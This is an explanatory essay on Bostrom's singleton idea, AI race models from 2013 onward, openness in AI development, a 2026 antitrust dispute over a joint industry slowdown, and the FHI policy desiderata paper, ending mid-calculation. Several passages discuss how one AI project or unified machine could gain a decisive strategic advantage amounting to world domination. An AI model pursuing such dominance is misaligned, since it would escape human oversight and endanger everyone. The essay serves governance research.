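# From singleton theory to AI governance research at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

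## The singleton idea and the institute where it was developed

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level and no rival able to challenge it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) set out the idea in *What is a Singleton?*, a seven-page note that the journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* published the following year. Bostrom had just founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford that lasted until 2024. The note is about the long-run future of civilisation, and Bostrom describes artificial intelligence as one of several technologies that could bring about a singleton.

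About a decade later, researchers at FHI turned to the more practical question of who should make the big decisions about AI, and under what rules. Their work grew into a research programme on AI governance, which left Oxford in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Many of the programme's concerns already appear in the 2005 note, including arms races and the danger of one actor pulling far ahead of the rest. It is harder to say how much of Bostrom's answer the researchers adopted, and that depends on exactly what his 2005 position was.

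### What counts as a singleton

The word comes from set theory, where a singleton is a set with exactly one member. A world order is a singleton if the agency at the top can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies or an alien civilisation were close enough to matter. Two singletons could exist in the same universe if they were too far apart ever to affect each other. The opposite is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers have comparable strength and no higher authority stands above them.

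Bostrom's examples of a possible singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A friendly superintelligent machine could also be one, provided that nothing else was strong enough to threaten it or block its plans. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability across practically all important tasks. A chess program that beats every human player is not superintelligent, because it is good at only one thing. Bostrom also mentions a "transcending upload", a human mind that has moved onto a computer and become superintelligent there.

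The oddest case on the list is a shared moral code, with no ruler or government. Suppose the code tells its followers to favor one another. Once enough people follow it and can check who complies and enforce the rules, outsiders are worse off than followers, so self-interest leads them to join. Bostrom counts this as a singleton if the code ends up covering everyone and is detailed enough to make world society act toward common goals. He also counts a world in which all advanced cultures have come to hold the same basic values.

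World government is therefore only one type of singleton. A singleton could contain an enormous variety of people and groups pursuing their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing only a few background conditions such as security. Bostrom warns against picturing a singleton as a giant human bureaucracy, with the usual rigidity and micromanagement, because only some possible singletons would fit that description.

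All these arrangements can solve global coordination problems. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made that ability the defining characteristic of a singleton. This makes the claim that a singleton would solve such problems true by definition, and leaves the interesting questions of which kinds are possible and how they might arise. The two powers in the 2005 definition give the idea more content. A set of treaties that kept arms races in check, but that any great power could quit, would not qualify under it, because it could not defend its own supremacy.

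### The case for and the case against

A coordination failure occurs when parties acting separately reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than if they had acted together. For example, two rival states that both build expensive weapons end up poorer, and no safer, than if neither had. But each has a reason to build, because it gains an advantage if the other doesn't and avoids falling behind if the other does. Neither can rely on the other's promise to stop if it has no way to check for cheating or punish it. An agency with authority over both states could do the checking and punishing, which would remove their reason to arm.

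Bostrom names four problems that may have no solution while many independent agencies share the top level. One is the arms race, especially in future weapons that use nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Such races are costly even when no war follows. Another is a race to colonise space. The economist Robin Hanson built a model in which, without a singleton, competing colonisers burn up the "cosmic commons", the resources of space that nobody yet owns. Bostrom also worries about where evolution might lead, because competition favours the traits that leave the most descendants, and these may not be traits anyone values. A singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed.

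Extreme inequality, the remaining item, fits the pattern less well. In this scenario, a single state, elite group or individual obtains superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology before anyone else, then uses it to harm the rest of humanity or to seize enormous resources. The winner does very well, so the outcome is not bad for all parties. The winner might also become a singleton, which is awkward for an argument in favour of singletons. Bostrom answers that a singleton already in place could have shared the benefits more fairly. This works best if the agreement comes early, while nobody knows who will win and everyone has reason to fear losing. A clear leader has much less reason to sign.

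Bostrom raises the main objection in the same note. States can go bad too, but if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes with it: "All the eggs are in one basket." In a world of many states, outside pressure limits the damage. A country with a ruinous economic system falls behind its competitors, and other states may intervene. Some of its people emigrate, foreign technology filters in, and reformers can point to more flourishing societies. A bad singleton faces none of these pressures because there is nothing outside it. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might reduce the hazard by keeping up a diversity of societies within itself. That could slow a good singleton's decay, but it wouldn't help against one that was bad from the start.

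A lesser drawback is that some singletons would add layers of bureaucracy. Whether the gains from coordination outweigh this inefficiency depends on how severe the coordination problems are. Trying to create a singleton by force while opponents still have real power could be very dangerous. Bostrom adds that in some situations trying to prevent one could be dangerous too.

The "singleton hypothesis" is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton, whether or not that would be good. Bostrom thought in 2005 that this was "more likely true than not", but he gave no date or more exact probability in the note. His main evidence is a historical trend toward larger units of organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms, city-states and nation states to today's international bodies. Extrapolating that far from one trend is a stretch. Bostrom counts the League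 of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited world government, and neither came close to having the two powers that define a singleton.

The note gives other reasons why a singleton might form, though. The League of Nations and the United Nations both grew out of world wars, and another catastrophe could build support for something stronger. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection, "mind-control technologies", improved communications and AI could all make a singleton easier to create. Widespread cryptography, however, would hamper any singleton that relied on strong central control. And if the drawbacks of a singleton look too great, "enlightened resistance" might make one less likely.

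At the end, Bostrom suggests that a singleton might be permanent if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges before they emerge. This makes the eggs-in-one-basket objection much more serious, because the same technology would protect a bad singleton from overthrow just as well as it would protect a good one.

### How one project could pull ahead

The 2005 note has only a few lines on how a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology might give one agency a decisive lead. Bostrom made the full argument in *Superintelligence*, where he uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology or other power large enough to achieve complete world domination. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), *Superintelligence* began as one chapter of a planned book on existential risk and outgrew it.

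Whether anyone gets such a lead depends partly on how quickly AI improves. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century, including the fission bomb and human spaceflight, and found that the gap between the leader and its nearest rival ranged from about one month to sixty months. If AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete that transition before another begins it. If the transition takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

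The cases in between are less obvious. In one of the book's examples, the climb takes a year and the leader is six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the system contributes more to its own improvement than all its human developers do, and fast for the last three. When the leader reaches strong superintelligence, its rival is at month six, three months short of the fast stretch, and is therefore vastly less capable.

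A leader would still have to choose to use the advantage. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not impose a world government. Bostrom lists reasons why human organisations hold back, such as risk aversion, the burdens of conquest and the fear that a smaller clique will turn on the others. He argues that few of these restraints might apply to a unified machine.

Readers questioned the size of the jump early on. In an online discussion of the chapter, *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano noted that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant objected that a project might need to outmatch only the world's armies, or might steal what it could not make. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change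 could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### What AI governance means

AI governance is the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Allan Dafoe, the political scientist who led the work at FHI, distinguished two senses of governance in his slides *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019). In the descriptive sense, governance is whatever processes people use to make and carry out decisions. In the normative sense, it is a *good* set of such processes, which usually means effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive ones.

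In *AI Governance*, the programme's research agenda, Dafoe (2018) distinguishes governance from the neighbouring field of AI safety. He assigns to safety the technical questions of how to build AI, and to governance the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. According to Sandberg, FHI took up governance because a technical solution to safety might not be enough if nobody put it into practice. In a later handbook chapter with the same main title, Dafoe (2022) also includes the policy and research efforts to make AI go well in the field.

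None of these definitions requires a single agency at the top. A singleton would be one way to govern AI, and a treaty between rival powers would be another.

### Six elements of singleton thinking

With the fuller account of decisive advantage added, the position has six elements:

1. The gravest dangers come from coordination failure.
2. A single agency at the highest level is the remedy.
3. Such an agency will probably form.
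4. A decisive technological lead is one route to it.
5. Surveillance and enforcement technology make it feasible, and perhaps permanent.
6. Its political form stays open. It could be a republic, a dictatorship, a machine or a shared moral code.

A person can accept some of these ideas and reject others. Someone who fears coordination failure most may still prefer agreements among rivals to a single agency. Someone who expects a singleton may dread it, and Bostrom himself thought singletons could be good, bad or neutral. Leaving the singleton's political form open makes the remedy easier to endorse in the abstract, but gives governments little guidance on what to do next. Surveillance is awkward for everybody, since the tools that could enforce an arms agreement could also keep a tyrant in power. Bostrom later discussed such tools as part of "stabilization", meaning measures that prevent anyone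 from developing or using world-destroying technology.

### Main documents and events, 2005 to 2024

Several of the papers have two dates, because the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) often released a paper as a technical report years before a journal published it. The earlier years are listed in FHI's *Archived Papers*, and most of the rest are in Sandberg's history.

- **2005:** Bostrom founds FHI and writes the singleton note, which appears in print in 2006.
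- **2013:** Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman release *Racing to the Precipice*, a model of competition between AI projects. The journal version follows in 2016.
- **2014:** Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*.
- **2015:** FHI researchers receive $1.8 million in the first grant round of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation.
- **2016:** Bostrom releases a paper on openness in AI development (journal version 2017). With Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, he also circulates a first version of a paper on policy desiderata, the properties that a good policy should have. The final version appears in 2020.
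- **2017:** Dafoe joins FHI, starts its Governance of AI Program and drafts the research agenda. Katja Grace and colleagues survey AI researchers about the future of their field.
- **2018:** FHI and its partners publish a report on malicious uses of AI, and Jeffrey Ding publishes a study of China's AI strategy. The finished research agenda comes out on 27 August, with the name "Centre for the Governance of AI" on its cover.
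- **2019:** Bostrom publishes "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" in a journal, and Eric Drexler publishes *Reframing Superintelligence*.
- **2020:** Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a "windfall clause" for sharing AI profits. On 17 September, Dafoe (2020), in *AI governance*, explains how research of this kind might do some good.
- **2021:** Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe publish a study of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 proposal for international control of nuclear technology. GovAI leaves the university, a direct spin-out of FHI in the words of the journalist Tom Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*.
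- **2024:** Oxford closes FHI on 16 April.

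## The race model of 2013 and the openness paper of 2017

In the 2005 note, Bostrom listed arms races among the problems that a singleton could solve, but he did not explain what makes one race more dangerous than another. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) addressed that question with a small mathematical model of teams competing to build the first advanced AI. They assumed that this AI would be extremely powerful and that a careless team would be more likely to cause a disaster with it. They did not estimate how likely a disaster is. The model is meant to show whether changing one condition, such as the number of teams, makes the race safer or more dangerous.

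### How the race works

Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, whatever precautions the losers took.

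A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. The teams don't care who wins when e = 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

The maximum capability, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution gains a team at most one point, which is a lot when capabilities range from 0 to 1 but much less when they range from 0 to 4.

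Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The easiest case to follow has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ (delta) and chooses safety s. To overtake, the laggard has to set its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what a rival's success is worth. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

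s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety to Δ/e without tempting the laggard to undercut it, and going lower would only add risk. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller.

With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster drops to 60%. A more careful leader would lose the race. If it chose safety of 0.6, for example, the laggard could win with safety just under 0.4. The laggard's expected payoff would then also be just under 0.4, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 if it gave up. Once enmity is as low as the gap, the leader can take full precautions. The laggard never wins in this version of the model, but the leader takes risks because the laggard could win if the leader were more careful.

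### More information and more teams

"Racing to the Precipice" compares this public-information case with two others. In one, each team knows only its own capability. In the other, no team knows any capability, including its own. The paper describes this last case as close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard advanced AI would be to build. Its formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

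| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the 2013 model, the race is safest when teams know nothing about their relative positions. A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result, and doing so would add risk to races it would have won anyway.

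The last two columns only partly support Armstrong and colleagues' summary that more information means more danger. In the second row, the race is safer when both teams know everything. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take big risks, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, a strong leader will take risks too if the runner-up is close behind. As skill becomes more important, it becomes rare for every team to be weak faster than it becomes rare for a strong leader to have a close rival, so secrecy looks better in the lower half of the table.

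Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster. With public information and both μ and enmity (e) at 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 67% to 83%. With private information, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster. When e is 0.5, five teams are much more dangerous than two if μ is 2 (44% against 19%), but slightly safer if μ is 4 (4.0% against 4.7%), because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

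The practical suggestions are to build trust, share discoveries, merge projects, agree on common aims, and steer research toward approaches in which cutting corners gains little. These suggestions keep Bostrom's idea that the danger comes from coordination failure, but they do not require a single agency at the top, since independent teams become safer as their enmity falls. The model lacks any way to enforce an agreement, and enforcement was the main reason for wanting a singleton.

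### Openness and the size of the lead

If a leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, anything that helps rivals catch up could be dangerous, including publishing research. Bostrom examined this possibility in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). OpenAI had recently launched with openness as part of its identity. Elon Musk, one of its founders, had argued that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give AI to as many people as possible.

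Bostrom uses "openness" mostly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific insights promptly. He sees few drawbacks in the short run, because software can be copied at almost no cost and openness lets more people benefit from what already exists. The effect over a somewhat longer period is less clear. A firm that cannot profit from its ideas may invest less in research, but open research reduces duplicated work, and talented researchers like to work where they can publish. Bostrom's best guess is that a developer speeds up progress by being a little more open, and that this is good on balance.

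The long run looks different because of two problems. The control problem is how to make an advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem, as Bostrom calls it, is how to get the people or institutions that control such an AI to use it for the common good. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks and more groups work near the frontier.

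A small lead leaves little time for safety. Suppose a control method needs six months of extra work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a lead of a year could do that work and stay ahead, but one with a lead of a month would lose the race to someone less careful. A developer with a small lead would face the same problem if safeguards made its AI run a hundred times slower. In the 2013 model, halving the gap from 0.2 to 0.1 at enmity of 0.5 cuts the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.2.

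Openness also makes it less likely that one developer gets far enough ahead to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Bostrom accepts this argument for openness, but adds that who might win depends on what limits progress. If computing power is the bottleneck, influence goes to those who can pay for it, mostly existing governments and large companies, whereas a small group may get lucky if the last obstacle is a single clever idea.

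A footnote in the paper gives a simple model of this. In it, a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each key idea within some period, and a team of seven, searching at seven times the rate, has a 52% chance. If development is closed and each must find three ideas, the team is about 142 times as likely to succeed. If two of the ideas are already public, it is only about five times as likely. Openness could therefore help a small group capture the future even though it makes a monopoly less likely overall.

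Bostrom treats the chance of a singleton as a separate issue, since a singleton could represent many people's wishes. Openness lowers that chance, and he thinks this "might be catastrophic". He worries that some future technology will favour attack over defence. If engineering a devastating microorganism becomes cheap while protection stays expensive, one of many independent powers will probably release it eventually. He also fears that powers competing without global coordination would multiply digital minds until they lived at the edge of subsistence. A careful leader, moreover, might use its advantage to form a singleton and stop others from launching unsafe AI. In 2017 Bostrom still saw a singleton as a remedy and a technological lead as one way to create it.

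He was not persuaded that many AIs of similar strength would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same public code might all have the same flaw, and a balance of power among machines would not necessarily protect humans. He noted that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other hominid species.

Bostrom still favours openness about safety techniques, and generally about a project's goals and governance. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to rush, which corresponds to lower enmity in the race model. He suggests cross-holdings of stock and joint research ventures to create that expectation. He is less sure about revealing capabilities, and cites the race model as a reason for caution. Early openness about code might do little harm, because the information would have spread by the final stage anyway. But a developer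 that can stop publishing at any time has not really committed itself to sharing.

Whether openness is desirable also depends on whose welfare counts. Almost 1% of the human population dies each year, so someone who prioritizes people alive now has a strong reason to want advanced AI sooner. Bostrom calls the analysis tentative, and he does not measure how much openness narrows a lead.

### Objections and later models

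Much of the race model's result comes from its assumed payoffs. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team, and they use a single number, enmity, to represent all the reasons a team might dislike losing. They do not explain where enmity comes from or how to measure it. They also leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

Enmity may depend partly on how people talk about the race. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom the 2013 report thanks for helpful discussions, argued that describing AI development as a race can do harm. The model offers one explanation, because if governments or companies come to regard a rival's success as a disaster, enmity rises and safety falls, even though nobody's capability has changed.

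Another weakness is that the team with the highest score always wins, although real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a quantity called decisiveness, which determines how much a lead improves the odds. In its formula, a team whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins 55% of the time at decisiveness 1, 77% at 6 and 98% at 20. As decisiveness grows without limit, the paper's public-information results become those of the 2013 model.

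Luck generally makes the race safer, because cutting corners no longer guarantees a win. It also limits the finding that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge, which now holds only when the race is highly decisive. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with enmity at 0.9, the switch happens at a decisiveness of about 6. Below that, the benefit of discovering that the rivals are far apart outweighs the danger of discovering that they are close. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge.

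Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Better information would probably have slowed this race. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without provoking a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one historical example for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information. These examples show that the mechanisms are plausible but don't test how often they operate.

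The 2013 race also ends after one move, while *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing over many periods. Their knowledge grows by chance, and in each period a state can deploy the technology, deploy a weaker but safer version, or wait until it understands the technology better. Either state can cause the disaster, whereas a laggard in the 2013 model sets the leader's safety level but never builds anything dangerous itself.

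If a laggard can deploy first, a close race is sometimes safer than one with a wide gap. When enmity is high and the laggard is still capable, it may gamble on an unsafe version because that is its only chance of winning. As it catches up, it has less need to gamble and the shared risk falls. When enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back, and catching up makes the race more dangerous, as in the earlier model. This weakens the general argument against openness, since helping a desperate rival catch up could reduce the danger.

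Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, an effect they call risk compensation. If the most powerful version of a weapon is so risky that both states leave it alone, removing part of the risk may lead them to deploy it. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, or when the states were already deploying the most dangerous version.

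Rivals stuck in a race like this may still be able to make a deal. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager modelled a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Each side does better by keeping the pact than by breaking it, so the pact needs no higher authority and is a direct alternative to a singleton. When the rewards for being ahead are high, though, it works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too small nor too large.

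### The 2026 dispute over a joint slowdown

These later models are mainly about states, whose rivalry is still a concern. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, opens with the expectation that the race between the United States and China will intensify. But the 2013 model applies just as well to companies, and in 2026 several leading AI companies publicly discussed slowing down together.

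In July, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they called on the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The statement is some of the best evidence that the pressure in the race model is real, though it shows what insiders believe, not how much safety they have given up.

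On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Antitrust law was an obvious obstacle because it forbids competitors to agree to restrict competition. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted the US government to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work could begin without one.

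Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class, arguing that a joint slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. The case, Buist v. Anthropic, relies on the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, noted that the complaint is built from the companies' public statements. A court may therefore have to decide whether endorsing a rival's essay amounts to an agreement.

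The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation or an exemption. If the race model is right, a company with a narrow lead would risk losing it by slowing down alone. A law that applied to every company would avoid this problem, and American AI companies, unlike rival states, already have a government above them. But that government has no such authority over developers in China, and President Trump rejected the calls for regulation.

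Officials were suspicious of the companies' motives. In September the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). By October the administration was calling the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse, although they too proposed a way to structure safety talks. The companies had some support in Congress, where senators had tried to add an exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

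The companies may not need an exemption for much of what they want to do. The lawyer Evan Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Many wanted guidance instead, such as business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan.

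One of those experts pointed to the *National Society of Professional Engineers* case of 1978, in which the Supreme Court refused to accept public safety as a justification for engineers' ban on competitive bidding. Sharing test results or safety techniques may be easy to defend as helping competition, but an agreement to slow down is harder to defend because it is meant to make AI safer by reducing competition.

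## The policy desiderata paper, 2016 to 2020

The race model and the openness paper each deal with one problem, while *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, considers what any good plan for governing superintelligence would have to achieve, whatever its author's politics. The paper, first released in 2016 under another title, lists twelve desiderata, or properties that a good policy should have. One of them may require that somebody be able to establish a singleton, in case no milder measure would prevent a catastrophe.

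Bostrom and his co-authors assume, rather than argue, that superintelligence could arrive this century, that cheap machines could then do almost all human work, including scientific research, and that the economy would grow far faster than it does now. They suggest that anyone who finds this implausible can treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise.

### From working paper to book chapter

*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence* first appeared in December 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) numbered this release version 3.4. At the time, Dafoe was still an assistant professor at Yale University, and Flynn managed research projects at FHI. The title later became "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI" and, by version 4.3 in 2018, "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field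 Approach". Oxford University Press published the paper under that last title in 2020, as a chapter in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by the philosopher S. Matthew Liao.

The tone became more cautious after 2016. In the 2016 abstract, Bostrom and colleagues wrote that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". In 2018 they called it a "speculative prospect", and Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) kept that phrase in the published chapter, whose abstract is almost the same as the 2018 one.

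In the LessWrong post *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader compared the paper's 2016 and 2018 versions. The 2016 version only alluded to the vector field method. Its last group of desiderata, "Mode", had a single entry, "Responsibility and wisdom", but by 2018 the group was called "Process" and had three entries. The reader wondered whether the method moved to the front because people kept taking the paper for an argument about values. However, the 2016 abstract already contains the method's basic idea, since it defines desiderata as considerations that deserve more weight in long-term AI policy than in other policy.

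The idea of emergency stabilization also predates the 2018 revision. Bostrom (2017) listed "conditional stabilization" as a "desired property" in *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, a set of slides from January 2017, about a month after the working paper came out. Neither the 2016 abstract nor the 2018 one mentions singletons or stabilization. The LessWrong comparison, which did not go section by section, records no change in that part of the text.

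### How the vector field method works

Bostrom and colleagues ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever those priorities are today. People who argue about policy usually start instead from a moral or political standard. They defend it against its rivals, or they assume it and work out what follows, perhaps doing the same for other standards.

Their example is economic equality. Some people think equality is a central goal for the state, and others think the state should only relieve the worst poverty. Let X be the weight a person thinks states should give to equality under present conditions. The next step is to identify circumstances, Y, that do not hold now but would hold around the arrival of superintelligence, such as machines replacing most human labour, and to work out how Y should change that weight. The new weight is f(X), where f is a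 rule for adjusting any starting position.

In the simplest case, f adds a fixed amount. If Y justifies an increase of 1, a person who gives equality a weight of 2 out of 10 moves to 3, and a person who gives it 7 moves to 8. They disagree as much as before, but both now have reason to support a policy that does a little more for equality. f can also be more complicated and change what people should mean by equality. For instance, once basic goods are nearly free, gaps in income might matter less and gaps in control over AI might matter more.

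The term "vector field" comes from mathematics, where it means a space with an arrow attached to every point, like the wind arrows on a weather map. In the paper, each point is a political position, and its arrow shows the direction in which superintelligence should shift that position. Bostrom and colleagues use the term as a metaphor and do not calculate any weights.

The method fails if the arrows form no pattern. If every ideology had to respond to superintelligence in its own way, f would be just a "lookup table" with a separate entry for each ideology. Policy analysts would then have to go back to arguing for one standard or working through many.

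Because some patterns are harmful, Bostrom and colleagues admit only desiderata that also pass a basic test of universalizability, which means that people could still want the change if everyone adopted it. Suppose the special circumstances give A a stronger reason than usual to harm B, and B a stronger reason to harm A. The general advice would be to "put greater emphasis on attacking each other", and nobody would want everyone to follow it. The test also excludes individually sensible moves that produce coordination failures. For teams in a race like the one in the 2013 model, "cut safety" fails and "prevent races" passes.

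### What the desiderata require

The twelve desiderata fall into four groups. Efficiency is about the total good that becomes available, and allocation is about who gets it. Population is about the creation of new beings, especially digital ones, and process is about how people make the decisions.

| Group | Desideratum | What a good policy would bring about |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Expeditious progress | Safe superintelligence eventually, and useful products soon |
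| Efficiency | AI safety | Affordable ways to control AI, and conditions that encourage developers to use them |
| Efficiency | Conditional stabilization | Drastic protective measures in time, if catastrophe would otherwise follow |
| Efficiency | Non-turbulence | Political order that survives very fast change |
| Allocation | Universal benefit | A share of the gains for everyone who bears the risk |
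| Allocation | Epsilon-magnanimity | Support for widely acceptable causes once they cost only a tiny share of resources |
| Allocation | Continuity | No needless upheaval in who holds wealth and power |
| Population | Mind crime prevention | Little or no mistreatment of sentient digital minds |
| Population | Population policy | Coordinated, far-sighted decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | First-principles thinking, wisdom and technical understanding | Decision-makers who have all of these to an unusual degree |
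| Process | Speed and decisiveness | Fast decisions that take effect worldwide, or a slower pace of AI development |
| Process | Adaptability | Rules and norms that people can revise to fit new conditions |

How fast a person should want AI to advance depends on their age and patience. The openness paper had already noted that people alive now have a reason to want advanced AI soon, and Bostrom and colleagues add that it might end death from old age. But its arrival would be dangerous, so someone who cares little about the distant future might prefer to postpone it until just before their own death, when they have less to lose.

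Fast change can also undo existing agreements. Governments may rush through bad regulations, or pass good ones that are soon out of date. The risk is greater between countries than within them, because international institutions are weaker and new norms often take years or decades to negotiate.

The paper introduces its argument for universal benefit with the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If superintelligence could destroy humanity, its developers expose her to that risk without asking her, so fairness requires that she get part of the benefit if things go well. She could not collect damages after a disaster, since nobody would be left to pay or receive them. Bostrom and colleagues generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which people receive something for bearing a risk when full compensation for the harm would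 be impossible or unlikely. They add that a clumsy version could discourage useful experiments by making innovators pay for the risks they create without rewarding them for the good they do.

Self-interest also favors sharing the benefits while nobody knows who will build superintelligence, as Bostrom noted in 2005. An extra dollar is usually worth less to a rich person than to a poor one, so most people should prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of a fortune. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather control one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none, even though the expected number of lives is one in both cases.

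"Mind crime" means a computation that is wrong in itself, whatever its effects on the outside world, because it creates a sentient mind and mistreats it. Such minds might be easy to overlook because they would have no face or voice, and because developers could create them by accident, since training an AI system often involves making many partly working agents. It may also be hard to tell what would count as mistreatment, since a digital mind could respond very differently from an animal to the same treatment.

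Digital minds could also multiply very quickly. A state that supports every child whose parents cannot provide for it would soon go bankrupt if parents could copy themselves at will. Similarly, a faction could win elections by making more voters. A society that gave digital persons the vote would have to restrict copying, accept that influence goes to whoever can afford the most copies, or give up equal votes for all. One version of the third option treats votes as an inheritance, so that a person who makes a copy splits one vote with it. Hanson has suggested giving more voting power to minds that run on faster computers, which would make it pointless to run many slow, cheap copies but would favour the rich.

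### A basic income from 5% of world output

Epsilon-magnanimity is the hope that whoever controls the wealth of a superintelligent economy will give at least a tiny part of it to causes that few people oppose except because of their cost. The name comes from mathematics, where "epsilon" stands for a very small positive quantity. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate the idea with a guaranteed income of $40,000 a year for every person.

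At the 2018 population of 7.6 billion, this would cost

$40,000 × 7.6 billion = $304 trillion a year.

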